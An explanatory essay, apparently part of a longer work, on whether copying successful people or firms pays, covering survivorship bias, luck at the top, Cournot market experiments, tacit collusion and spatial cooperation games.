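In the published version of *Imitation and luck* (2009), Offerman and Schotter conclude that imitating the best describes behaviour well across their tasks, although it is not optimal in any of them. They also found that the chance to look at others made people appear more willing to take risks. These participants may have had the same taste for risk as everyone else and copied people whose gambles had paid off, but an economist who saw only their final decisions, and explained them by expected utility, might conclude that they liked risk more. In psychology,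 Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019) similarly report in *When Imitating Successful Others Fails* that examples of accidental success inspire risky decisions and can reduce performance.

An observer could correct for this by comparing the average result of each decision, but she would need to know how everyone who took a given risk had done, not just the winners. A ranked list contains this information if she also looks up the people at the bottom. In the takeover game, she doesn't need other people's results, because she can work out the average result of every bid from the rules.

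### Failures that nobody sees

Outside the laboratory, people often don't see the worst results. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), the organisation theorist Jerker Denrell points out that firms learn from other firms that still exist, after many others have been eliminated. Books and the business press also concentrate on successful firms. Denrell shows that, as a result, a risky practice can seem to improve performance even when it is unrelated to performance among all the firms that ever tried it.

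Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn 10. Another 100 firms adopt a bold strategy, and half of them earn 40 while the other half lose 20 and close. Both strategies average 10. But a consultant who studies the 150 firms still open will find that the bold ones earn 40 and the cautious ones earn 10. Although her measurements are correct, she will recommend the bold strategy, which earns no more on average and puts half the firms that try it out of business.

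More data of the same kind would not help her, because a thousand more survivors would show the same gap. She needs to know how many bold firms started and how badly the failed ones did. If she learns only that half of the bold firms closed, she still can't tell whether the bold strategy is better. It is better if the closed firms lost less than 20 each on average, and worse if they lost more. Bankruptcy records or a list of every firm founded in a given year might provide both figures. Alchian's coin-tossers pose the same problem.

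People do not always see why they would need information about failures. When Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures as well as successes, they replied, "We haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success!" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004).

Proportional imitation does not solve this problem either. Among surviving firms, a cautious firm that sees a bold one has a reason to switch, but no bold firm sees a better result than its own. The bold strategy would therefore spread among survivors even if each of its failures had lost 50, making it much worse than the cautious strategy. Schlag's guarantee holds only if people who did badly remain in the population, where they can learn from others and switch.

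*When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, shows that the average skill of surviving firms can rise at first and then fall as selection continues. Surviving many rounds of competition therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm is well run. The result holds in a simple model where performance is skill plus chance and less skilled firms do not take more risks than others.

### When the best result is a weaker sign than the second best

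Suppose now that an observer sees everyone, including the failures. She might accept that the most successful person was lucky and still copy him, on the grounds that he is probably also the most skilled. In many cases she would be right. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, and luck varies equally for everyone, her best estimate of a person's skill is

average + (skill variance / (skill variance + luck variance)) × (score − average)

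Suppose the average score is 50 and the variance of luck is three times the variance of skill. A score of 90 then indicates an expected skill of 60, and a score of 70 indicates 55. Someone choosing whom to copy should expect much less of the top scorer than his score suggests, but should still prefer him.

In 2012, Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that copying by results can fail when luck affects some people's results much more than others'. Suppose 1,000 traders fall into two groups, and a fifth of each group is skilled. In the first group, 800 traders make many small trades, and the skilled ones score 70 while the rest score 50. The other 200 traders stake everything on one trade, which gives a score of 100 or 0 with equal probability, whatever their skill.

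| Score | Number of traders | Share who are skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 70 | 160 | 100% |
| 50 | 640 | 0% |
| 0 | 100 | 20% |

The top scorers are no better than an average trader, while everyone in second place is skilled. The traders with the worst score are also better on average than those who scored 50. A score of 100 is poor evidence of skill because nobody in this market can reach it by skill alone.

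In Denrell and Liu's other mechanism, each success makes the next one more likely, as when a hit song gets more airtime because it is already a hit. Oikofuge's blog post on this research, *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, describes the model, in which people succeed or fail repeatedly. Extremely skilled people gain little from this mechanism, because they would have succeeded nearly every time anyway. Moderately skilled people can gain a lot, and there are far more of them. Most people at the very top are therefore moderately skilled and had early luck, so the average skill there is lower than it is slightly further down.

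Liu and Tsay describe an example from the American pop charts, based on 8,297 acts between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked on average between 40th and 45th place. Acts that reached places 22 to 30 did best with their next single. Some decline after a hit would occur even if luck affected every act equally, so the decline alone shows little. The later success of the acts in places 22 to 30 is stronger evidence, because equal, normally distributed luck would not lead them to do better than the top acts.

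As Oikofuge recounts, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared the wages of 49,000 Swedish men around the age of 40 with their scores on a cognitive test from military service. Scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year and then levelled off rather than reversing, apart from a slight fall at the very top. This fits Denrell and Liu's model, but the men at the top may also have had richer families, or strengths such as motivation and social skill that the test did not measure. The result still suggests that someone who copies high earners in the hope of copying the cleverest people gains nothing by choosing those who earn more than about 600,000 kronor.

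To correct for this kind of luck, an observer needs to know not only how large luck is on average, but also whether skill alone could have produced such a result, whether some people took much larger gambles than others, and how much early success led to later success. She can find out some of this. A long series of independent results from the same trader would let her distinguish skill from a single lucky bet. A long career is less informative when early success brings better opportunities, because later results then still partly reflect the initial luck.

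Copying the second best does not always solve the problem, because luck does not always matter most at the top. Liu and Tsay compared academic papers' citation counts with the number of votes the papers received for impact in an exploratory survey. Among moderately highly cited papers, particularly in management, more citations could go with fewer votes. In the model they built to explain this, average papers reach that middle range through early luck, such as a famous author or a fashionable topic, while some better papers with a bad start remain just below it. A reader who skipped the most cited papers and chose from the next group down would be using citations in the range where they were least reliable.

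## Copying successful competitors in market experiments

A farmer who copies the best harvest in the valley may be copying luck, but copying the most profitable firm in a market can go wrong even when luck plays no part, because each firm's profit depends on how much the others sell. The two bakers who both ended up baking a lot had this problem. Economists use a larger version of it in many of their laboratory tests of copying by results. In this version, firms that calculate end up with very different prices from firms that copy.

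### The quantity-setting market

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described this market in 1838. Suppose three firms bottle the same spring water, which costs them nothing. Each firm decides how many units to bottle, and the price then falls until buyers take everything:

price = 120 − total output

A firm that knows this formula can work out its best response. If its rivals bottle R units between them, a firm that bottles q units earns q × (120 − R − q), which is highest when q = (120 − R) / 2. When the rivals bottle 30 each, R is 60 and the best response is also 30, so 30 each is the Nash equilibrium.

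| Outcome | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest joint profit | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Nash equilibrium | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Competitive outcome | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The firms would earn the highest combined profit by bottling 20 each, but any one of them could then raise its own profit to 1,500 by bottling 30. In the competitive outcome, the price falls to the marginal cost of zero, which is best for buyers but leaves the firms with no profit.

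Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that firms that imitate the most profitable firm end up in the competitive outcome. Suppose all three firms bottle 30 and earn 900, and then one of them tries 40, perhaps by mistake. Total output rises to 100 and the price falls to 20. The firm that raised its output earns 800, and its rivals earn 600 each. Its profit has fallen by 100, but each rival's has fallen by 300, so it is now the most profitable firm in the market. The rivals copy it, the price falls to zero and nobody earns anything.

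This happens because all the firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, whichever firm sells the most earns the most. The copiers compare firms within a single round and don't check whether the leader earned more before it changed its output. The same comparison keeps them in the competitive outcome. If one firm cuts its output from 40 to 30, the price rises to 10 and the firm earns 300 instead of nothing. But its rivals earn 400 each, so it copies them and goes back to 40.

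When three copiers all bottle 30, they have no other output to copy, so Vega-Redondo assumed that firms occasionally pick an output at random. As these random choices become rarer, the share of time the market spends in the competitive outcome approaches 100%. This result applies to the very long run and does not predict how a market will look after 40 or 60 rounds.

Firms that calculate can also miss the equilibrium. If all three bottle 40 and each then chooses its best response to the others' last output, they will all switch to 20. The best response to that is 40, so they will alternate between 40 and 20 forever. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, prove for a market of four firms that best responses lead to the Nash equilibrium if chance sometimes makes a firm keep its old output.

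### Copying competitors or people in the same position

Firms in Vega-Redondo's model copy their competitors, while people in Schlag's models copy others who face the same problem elsewhere. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, show that this difference in who is copied is the main reason the models predict different market outcomes.

Suppose many towns each have three water firms, and every firm bottles 30 units and earns 900. One firm then raises its output to 40, which lowers its earnings to 800 and those of its two local rivals to 600. The rivals see the move as a success because the firm now earns more than they do, but a firm in another town, still earning 900, sees it as a failure and stays at 30.

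Now suppose that every firm in every town bottles 40 and earns nothing, and one firm cuts its output to 20, its best response. The price in its town rises to 20, so it earns 400 and its local rivals earn 800. Its rivals have no reason to copy it, but firms in other towns do, because they still earn nothing.

When people copy others in the same position in other markets, a change spreads only if it raised the profit of the firm that made it, so the market moves towards the Nash equilibrium. If they copy their competitors instead, a change spreads if the firm that made it earned more than its competitors, and the market moves towards the competitive outcome. Apesteguia and colleagues prove both results for any rule under which people sometimes copy the most successful action they see and never switch to one that did worse than their own. These rules include imitating the best and more cautious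 rules in which people copy only some of the time.

The copying rule matters more when people can see both groups. Suppose every firm bottles 40 and one cuts to 30, which earns it 300. Its local rivals see that 40 units earned 400 in their own town and nothing elsewhere. They stay at 40 if they judge an output by its best result, but switch to 30 if they judge it by its average, which is 200 for 40 units. One of the rules that Schlag found optimal for two observations is an exception to the general result. It sometimes leads people to copy a worse result than their own, and a market of people who use it can settle on any output, no matter whom they watch. Apesteguia and colleagues therefore say in the published version of *Imitation* that information explains most of the difference between the models, and the copying rule less.

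They tested the theory on 162 participants in Bonn. Each participant belonged to a population of nine and kept one of three roles for 60 rounds. In every round, the computer formed three new markets, each with one person from each role. Participants chose among five actions labelled *a* to *e*, which stood for outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40 in the water market above. Participants knew only that their payoff depended on their own choice and those of two other people, and that the rule linking choices to payoffs never changed. After each round, some saw the choices and profits of their two competitors, some saw those of the two people with the same role in other markets, and some saw both.

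| What participants saw | Simulated profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| People in the same role elsewhere | 855 | 805 |
| Both groups | 591 | 691 |
| Their own competitors | 205 | 605 |

These are average profits in the last 30 rounds. The simulated participants imitated the best 80% of the time and chose at random otherwise.

The theory predicts this order, and the differences are statistically significant. There were no such differences in the first round, before anyone had seen anything. Learning from one's own payoffs cannot explain the result, because someone who attends only to her own profits would behave the same way whatever she saw of other people's profits. Calculation doesn't easily explain it either, since none of the participants knew the formula for the price.

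The simulations match the size of the effect much less well. Seeing competitors instead of people in the same role reduced profit by 650 in the simulations but by only 200 in the experiment. Participants who saw their competitors competed harder, but on average they stayed far from the competitive outcome, where they would have earned nothing.

### How much of the behaviour was copying

Apesteguia and colleagues then checked whether individual decisions were consistent with imitating the best. They counted a decision as consistent if the participant chose the most profitable action she had just seen or kept her previous action. 58% of decisions were consistent, compared with 35% for simulated participants who chose at random but used each action as often as the real ones did. About a tenth of participants were consistent with the rule more than 80% of the time.

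The 58% overstates how much people copied, because it includes people who stayed with an action out of habit or whose own action had done best. A participant who ignored the others and repeated whatever had paid well would often fit the rule too. The figure is also modest, and about a third of decisions were switches to actions that the participant had not just seen anyone use.

Decisions to switch are better evidence. Among participants who changed their action, the chance of moving to the most profitable one rose with the gap between its profit and their own, as it does under proportional imitation. An extra 200 in that gap raised the chance by about 11 percentage points when participants could see their competitors, and by about five when they saw people in the same role. These effects remained when Apesteguia and colleagues allowed for the participant's past profits from each action,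 but the gap and the participant's own profit together explained less than a tenth of the variation in what people did.

Many participants also said that they had copied. Of the 54 who saw only their competitors, 39 said the competitors' payoffs had influenced them, while fewer mentioned their own past payoffs. Eight of the 54 had apparently worked out how the payoffs worked. One of them said that she had tried to get everyone to choose *a*, the action that was best for all three players, but that the others liked to play *e*.

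Surprisingly, people copied their competitors more than they copied people in the same role. They did not know that the three roles had the same payoffs, so copying someone in the same role was safer. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that copying may be especially attractive when a person competes directly with someone more successful, because it stops her from falling behind.

That suggestion also allows a rational explanation of the results. Suppose a firm cares about how far its profit exceeds its rivals' average. When all three firms bottle 30, their profits are equal, but a firm that moved to 40 would be ahead by 200. If every firm has this preference and calculates perfectly, the only equilibrium in which they all bottle the same amount is 40 each, so their market can look the same as one in which firms copy.

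The participants in Bonn could not have planned this from the start, because they did not know that a higher output would put them ahead. But they may have learned that it would by watching their competitors, and then chosen high outputs to win.

### What firms do when they can calculate

If people copy only because they have no other information, they should stop once they know how the market works. Huck and colleagues varied what participants knew about the market separately from what they knew about their rivals' results. The 120 participants at Humboldt University in Berlin played in fixed groups of four for 40 rounds, with a price of 100 minus total output and a cost of 1 per unit. Some knew the demand and costs and had an on-screen calculator that found the best response to any total output of the other firms. Others had only a rough description of the market or none at all. Some saw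 each rival's output and profit after every round, and others did not.

In this market, total output is 49.5 when joint profit is highest, 79.2 in the Nash equilibrium and 99 in the competitive outcome. The figures below are averages over the last 35 rounds.

| Knowledge of the market | Could not see each rival's results | Could see each rival's results |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with a calculator | 84 | 91 |
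| Rough description | not tested | 105 |
| None | 102 | 147 |

Participants who knew more about the market produced less, and participants who saw more information about their rivals produced more. In the 1997 version of the paper, Huck and colleagues regard the second result as support for Vega-Redondo's theory.

Some high figures in the table are not evidence of copying. Participants who knew nothing about the market and saw only their own profits had nobody to copy, yet they averaged 102, close to the competitive outcome. They started with very high outputs because they had no idea what a sensible output was, then gradually reduced them. The figure of 147 is even harder to explain by imitation. When total output is above 99, the price is below cost and the firm that produces the least loses the least, so firms that copy the most successful firm should cut their output. Huck and colleagues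 suspect that these participants did not understand the situation.

The increase from 84 to 91 is better evidence because both groups knew the whole market and had the same calculator, so confusion about demand or costs can't explain it. The comparison also weakens the explanation from spite, since participants who could not see each rival's profit still knew that all the firms had the same costs, and could have worked out that a firm that sold more than the others would earn more. But it does not rule out that seeing a rival ahead itself makes people want to catch up.

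Even with both kinds of information, people calculated more than they copied success. Huck and colleagues estimated how far participants who changed their output moved towards each possible target. With full information, they moved about 37% of the way towards their best response, 34% towards their rivals' average output and 11% towards the output of the most profitable firm. With only the rough description, they could not calculate a best response, and the figure for the most profitable firm rose to 44%. A few participants with full information still appeared to be pure imitators, and Huck and colleagues think they may account for the extra output.

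Movement towards the average matters because participants who moved this way were copying based on others' decisions, regardless of how successful those decisions were.

Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, tested a rule of this second kind in markets with three firms. A participant could copy the most successful firm or follow the "exemplary" firm, whose output would be best for everyone if all the firms adopted it. In the water market, if the firms bottle 20, 30 and 40, the one that bottles 40 earns the most, but the one that bottles 20 is exemplary. Copying the successful firm leads to the competitive outcome, following the exemplary firm leads to the highest joint profit, and learning to predict rivals and respond to them leads to the Nash equilibrium. The researchers gave participants one of three sets of information,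 each meant to favour one of these rules, and the outcomes largely matched their expectations.

In these experiments, the researchers decided what each participant saw. In *Information and learning in oligopoly*, Bigoni and Fort (2013) instead let participants choose what to look up, and analysed those choices together with their outputs. Participants mainly learned adaptively, adjusting to what their rivals had done before, but they also favoured outputs that had paid them well. Those who looked up what individual competitors had done tended to imitate the most successful one, which made markets more competitive. This is direct evidence that some people look for the information that copying requires and then use it. It does not show that looking made them copy, since people who already intended to copy had the most reason to look.

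Experimenters who made a market harder to understand did not find more copying of successful competitors, which is evidence against the idea that people fall back on copying success whenever thinking is hard. Copying success may also be harder than it looks, because a person has to compare several results, find the best one and connect it to an action. When researchers tested children aged 8 to 10, most did not copy success.

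### How fragile the theorem is

Vega-Redondo's result depends on two assumptions that real firms are unlikely to meet, one of which is that all firms have the same costs. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) proves that the slightest difference in costs undermines the result.

Suppose that bottling a unit of water costs one firm nothing and costs each of the other two firms 1. All three bottle 40 units, so the price is zero. If the lower-cost firm cuts its output to 39, the price rises to 1. It earns 39 while its rivals only break even, so they copy the cut. The lower-cost firm can keep leading them down this way, because its cost advantage always outweighs what it loses from a small enough cut. Random changes can therefore move the market away from the competitive outcome as well as towards it, and in the long run the firms spend some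 time at every output level they can all share.

The experiments in the same paper did not support this, because the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well when costs differed. That result supports the prediction but not the theory behind it, which in that case no longer implies that copiers should stay near the competitive outcome.

The theorem also assumes that firms remember only the last round. *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* shows that if firms remember even one earlier round, they can settle on any output between the Nash equilibrium and the competitive outcome.

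Suppose the three water firms bottle 36 units each and earn 432. One tries 40 and earns 320, while its rivals earn 288. A copier with no memory moves to 40, because 320 is the best result it sees, but a copier who remembers the previous round goes back to 36, which earned 432. If a firm instead cuts its output from 36 to 30, it earns 540 but its rivals earn 648, so the best result again came from bottling 36. Outputs below 30 do not last, because a firm that raises its output from such a level earns more than any firm earned before.

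The participants in Bonn could remember more than one round, which may be one reason their profits fell so much less than in the simulations. A person who moves to 40 and sees her profit fall round after round has evidence that something is wrong, even while she earns more than her competitors.

### Twelve hundred rounds

Most of these experiments lasted 40 to 60 rounds. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) shortened each round to four seconds, which allowed 72 students to play 1,200 rounds in under two hours. Participants chose an output by clicking on a screen that showed every firm's output and profit in the previous round. They played in markets of two or three firms and met new rivals after every 400 rounds. They knew that the rule linking outputs to payoffs was fixed and the same for everyone, but they did not know what the rule was.

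In this market, buyers spent a total of 120 no matter how much the firms produced, and each unit cost 10 to make. The firms' combined profit was therefore highest when they produced as little as the experiment allowed. The table gives the median output per firm.

| Rounds | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |
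| Competitive outcome | 6 | 4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Highest joint profit | 0.1 | 0.1 |

During the first 50 rounds, the markets were as competitive as in earlier experiments. Outputs then fell below the Nash equilibrium without settling there. In markets with two firms, the median profit in the last 400 rounds was 68.5, just under the 69 that firms would have earned under perfect collusion. Markets with three firms changed more slowly and varied more, but they also ended up between the Nash equilibrium and the highest joint profit.

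Participants in three-firm markets shifted from copying based on results to copying based on decisions. In the first 50 rounds, they closed about 66% of the gap between their own output and the highest output in the market, which was usually the most profitable, and gave no weight to their rivals' average. In the last 50 rounds, they closed 56% of the gap to that average and gave no extra weight to the highest output. Throughout the experiment, they also followed a form of own-payoff learning, continuing to change their output in the same direction after their profit rose and reversing direction after it fell.

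Together, these two habits make collusion possible without any agreement. If all the firms produce similar amounts and happen to cut output at the same time, all their profits rise, so they all keep cutting. Matching also penalizes a firm that raises its output alone. Suppose two water firms each bottle 30 and earn 1,800. If one raises its output to 40, it earns 2,000 in that round. The rival then matches it, and both earn 1,600. After its one-round gain of 200, the first firm earns 200 less than it originally did in every later round until it goes back to 30 and the rival follows.

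Collusion alone does not show that people were following simple rules, because a rational player who expected her rival to match her would also keep her output low. But the participants showed no tendency to choose best responses, early or late. When Friedman and colleagues paid them for correct answers about the game, most knew that they could gain by deviating from the joint-profit output, but very few knew that the Nash output was the best response to itself. They also knew when the game would end, and collusion often broke down in the last few rounds of a block, when rivals had little time left to retaliate. They seem to have understood the consequences of deviating but not the market as a whole.

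Collusion depends heavily on the number of firms. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with a market like the one Huck and colleagues used. Three of their six two-firm markets sustained the highest joint profit, and the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. With four firms, output fell for about 600 rounds and then levelled off, with the median still above the Nash equilibrium. Three of the six four-firm markets stayed near the competitive outcome throughout.

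One likely reason is that matching rewards restraint less when there are more firms. If one of two firms cuts its output by 12, a rival who matches it also cuts by 12. If one of four firms makes the same cut, each rival sees the average output of the other firms fall by only 4. Any rival who ignores the cut still earns more than the firm that made it.

Publishing individual firms' figures may increase competition at first and reduce it later, at least where there are few firms. Huck and colleagues noted that the European Commission often allowed trade associations to publish only industry totals, because firms that can watch one another may find it easier to collude. Their results suggested the reverse, since participants who saw individual figures competed harder. *Does Information about Competitors' Actions Increase or Decrease Competition* (2000) reached the same conclusion from markets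 in which firms set outputs or prices. But participants in the 1,200-round experiments also saw individual figures, and in markets with two or three firms they eventually used them to keep outputs low.

### Choosing between the rules

If people can abandon one rule for another, a model has to explain how they choose. *Evolving Rules* (2025) studies this problem theoretically, with firms that choose between imitating the best and playing a best response. The choice is not obvious, because copiers can earn more than a firm that calculates its best response. Suppose no firm in the water market can bottle more than 40. Two copiers have reached this limit, and the third firm calculates its best response, which is 20. The price is then 20, so each copier earns 800 and the third firm earns 400.

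The copiers earn twice as much as the optimiser, but only because the optimiser keeps its output low. If it copies them and raises its output to 40, the price falls to zero and all three firms earn nothing. A firm that picks the rule whose users earn more will therefore switch to copying. A firm that compares what it would earn itself under each rule will keep calculating, and will still earn the least of the three.

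## Whether people copy successful neighbours in cooperation games

Firms in the water market drove their own profits towards zero by copying the most profitable firm. In cooperation games, copying the most successful player can keep people cooperating when people who calculated would all stop. Researchers have tested this by placing people on virtual grids.

The game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, used these payoffs, in tenths of a euro: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and nothing for the cooperator if their choices differ. Each player had four neighbours and chose one action for all of them, so her earnings depended on how many of them cooperated:

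| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| She defects | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

Defecting earns 4 more than cooperating whatever the neighbours do, so if everyone chooses a best response, everyone defects. This prediction is most reliable for a single round. Over many rounds, a player who calculates might cooperate if she expects her neighbours to cooperate in return.

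### How copying can protect cooperators

A player who copies her most successful neighbour compares people in different positions. A cooperator among four cooperators earns 12, while a defector with only one cooperating neighbour earns 7. Cooperators can therefore survive if they form clusters, as Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in computer simulations in 1992.

Suppose nine cooperators (C) form a square on a large grid of defectors (D). The table shows what the players in and around the square earn.

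| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | D 4 | D 7 | D 7 | D 7 | D 4 |
| Row 2 | D 7 | C 6 | C 9 | C 6 | D 7 |
| Row 3 | D 7 | C 9 | C 12 | C 9 | D 7 |
| Row 4 | D 7 | C 6 | C 9 | C 6 | D 7 |
| Row 5 | D 4 | D 7 | D 7 | D 7 | D 4 |

Each player now copies the highest earner among herself and her four neighbours. The cooperators at the corners earn less than the defectors beside them, but they also see cooperators who earn 9, so they keep cooperating. The defector next to the middle of each side earns 7 and sees a cooperator who earns 9, so he switches. The cluster grows into a diamond of 13 players and then stops, because the defectors in its notches each have two cooperating neighbours and earn 10, more than any cooperator they can see.

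A square of four cooperators would not survive. Each would earn 6 and see defectors who earn 7, so all four would defect in the next round.

The diamond lasts only if everyone follows the rule exactly. If the player in the middle tries defecting once, she earns 16, so the four players around her copy her. The other eight see defectors who earned 10 and cooperators who earned at most 9, so they defect too, which ends all cooperation in the cluster.

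### What people did on the grids

Traulsen and colleagues arranged 400 biology students in groups of 16 on four-by-four grids whose opposite edges joined. After each of 25 rounds, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, so clusters could form. In the other ten, the computer moved everyone to a new place each round. About 70% of players cooperated at first in both versions. Cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the versions, and no stable clusters formed.

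The researchers checked 5,760 decisions by players with fixed neighbours against the rule of imitating the best. At the start, 62% of decisions fitted the rule and 38% did not. The share that did not fit shrank by about 4% of its size each round, which brings it to about 16% by the end. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) states that imitation leaves up to 38% of changes unexplained, but that figure describes the first rounds and is too high for the later ones.

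At the start, 62% of decisions fit the copying rule, but some may have fit by chance. With only two actions, a random choice fits the rule half the time. If the 38% of decisions that didn't fit were random, about as many random choices did fit, which leaves only 24% for real copying. Traulsen and colleagues built this assumption into a simulation, which reproduced the average level of cooperation.

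Exploration is easiest to see when a player switches to an action that none of her neighbours is using. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time (in only 45 cases), and defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 25% of the time (in 1,400 cases). Clusters of cooperators are unlikely to last at these rates. Five players in the diamond have only cooperating neighbours, and the chance that all five keep cooperating for another round is 0.72 to the fifth power, or 19%.

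According to *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, much of the theory concerns populations in which new strategies appear rarely. New strategies were not rare among these students, but their exploration was still declining when the game ended. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) limits the negative finding to the time spans that experiments can cover.

### Copying or coincidence

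Even decisions that fit the rule are weak evidence of copying, because defectors usually earn the most. With these payoffs, a cooperator earns more than a defector only if she has at least two more cooperating neighbours. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data and found that defection was almost always the best-paid action in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, seemed to be imitating. For example, if a defector earned the most in 95% of neighbourhoods, and players ignored their neighbours and defected 70% of the time, 68% of their decisions would still fit the rule (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05).

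To measure how much of the apparent imitation was coincidence, the researchers kept every player's choices but assigned each player random neighbours. Imitation fitted the real data slightly better than the shuffled data, and the difference was statistically significant.

In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) extended the test to two larger grids. They call the groups of Traulsen and colleagues the Plön experiment, after the town where that team was based.

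| | Plön | Madrid | Zaragoza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 240 in 15 groups | 169 | 625 |
| Grid | 4 × 4 | 13 × 13 | 25 × 25 |
| Neighbours | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rounds | 25 | 47 | 52 |

The Madrid and Zaragoza payoffs were more favourable to cooperators, since someone whose neighbours all defected lost nothing by cooperating. Even so, cooperation fell similarly in all three experiments, from between 55% and 70% at the start to between 15% and 35%. Between 63% and 76% of choices matched the best earner's, but shuffling the players produced similar figures.

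The level of cooperation is also hard to reconcile with strict copying. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, the original report on the Madrid experiment, simulated players on the same grid who always copied their most successful neighbour. Depending on the starting pattern, cooperation either vanished or became almost universal, but never settled at the level seen in people.

Conditional cooperation, a rule that ignores neighbours' payoffs, fitted all three experiments better. Conditional cooperators cooperate more when others do. In what Grujić and colleagues call moody conditional cooperation, a player does this only if she cooperated in the last round herself. After defecting, she becomes slightly less likely to cooperate as more of her neighbours do. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, modelled a population with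 a majority of moody conditional cooperators, some people who mostly defected and a few who mostly cooperated. The level of cooperation was the same on very different networks and with no network at all.

### A player's own earnings

These results suggest that neighbours' payoffs have little effect on a player's choices, but her own payoffs may still have a large effect. In the Plön game, a player's earnings in each round depended only on her own action and the number of neighbours who cooperated. A cooperator earned 12 if all four neighbours cooperated and 3 if only one did. If she just repeats actions that earned her more, she will cooperate again more often in the first case, and so look like a conditional cooperator.

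Own-payoff learning can also explain the part of the moody pattern in which defectors are less likely to switch to cooperation when more of their neighbours cooperated. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earned 16 and has good reason to defect again. One with no cooperating neighbours earned only 4 and may want to try cooperating. A wish to return other people's cooperation would produce the opposite pattern.

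In a 2007 network experiment, the economists Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel compared how players responded to their own payoffs and to their neighbours' payoffs. *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) reports that players sometimes imitated others, but their own payoffs affected their next choice more than their neighbours' payoffs did. Kirchkamp and Nagel also showed some players each neighbour's payoff and others only the average payoffs of nearby cooperators and defectors. This made no difference to behaviour, but players in both versions could see which action had earned more.

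### Showing and hiding others' earnings

In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), 144 people played for 50 rounds on four-by-four grids. Everyone saw what their neighbours chose, but only 80 saw what those neighbours earned.

Under some probabilistic copying rules, a fixed network sustains cooperation only if the ratio of its benefit to its cost exceeds the number of neighbours. In the Plön game, each player had four neighbours, but the ratio was only 3, because a cooperator gave up 1 to give each neighbour 3. Grujić and Lenaerts also raised the benefit to 5, above the threshold, and expected 45–60% of choices to be cooperative. Cooperation still fell from about 50% to 30% within roughly ten rounds, so low payoffs do not fully explain the earlier results.

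Seeing neighbours' earnings did not significantly change how cooperation was distributed across players. But a regression on individual decisions estimated that, halfway through the game, players cooperated about 33% of the time if they saw earnings and 40% if they did not. This result is less certain than it looks, because the regression treated each decision as independent even though there were only nine groups and players within a group influence each other. Among players who saw earnings, switching to a more successful neighbour's action was more likely when the gap in earnings was larger, as proportional imitation predicts.

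In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) had 200 participants play several games in groups of five. Participants could pay a small fee to look up information about the others in their group. Most requests were either for what all four others had chosen or for what two of them had chosen and earned. A month later, the researchers formed 16 groups of participants who had mainly looked up choices, eight groups of those who had mainly looked up earnings, and eight mixed groups.

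In a social dilemma, both kinds of people cooperated about equally often at first (36% and 35%). Over 20 rounds, groups that looked up others' success cooperated significantly less than the other groups, and earned less. The similar start suggests that they were not simply more selfish, but doesn't rule this out, because people who care more about money may both look up earnings and adjust their behaviour faster.

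Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017), in *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, varied what players could see in a public-goods game. In this game, players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares equally. Information about others never raised contributions and usually lowered them. Contributions were lowest when players could see how successful people behaved. In every version that gave players information, the median contribution fell below 3 units out of 20 by the last round, according to a supplementary figure.

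Burton-Chellew and colleagues conclude that players preferred copying successful people, who contributed less, to copying common behaviour. Another supplementary figure shows that players who received no information still tended to move towards their group's average, so such movement is not enough to show conformity. It can happen without copying because players who have given nothing or everything can only change their contribution in the direction of the average.

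### Copying others or learning how the game pays

A fall in contributions after players see others' earnings does not prove that they copied. Suppose four players each start with 20 units and contribute 20, 10, 10 and 0. The experimenter multiplies the total of 40 by 1.6 and splits it equally, so each player receives 16 and they end up with 16, 26, 26 and 36. A player who copies the top earner will contribute nothing next time, but so will a player who wants to earn as much as possible and works out from the four results that each unit she contributes returns only 0.4 to her.

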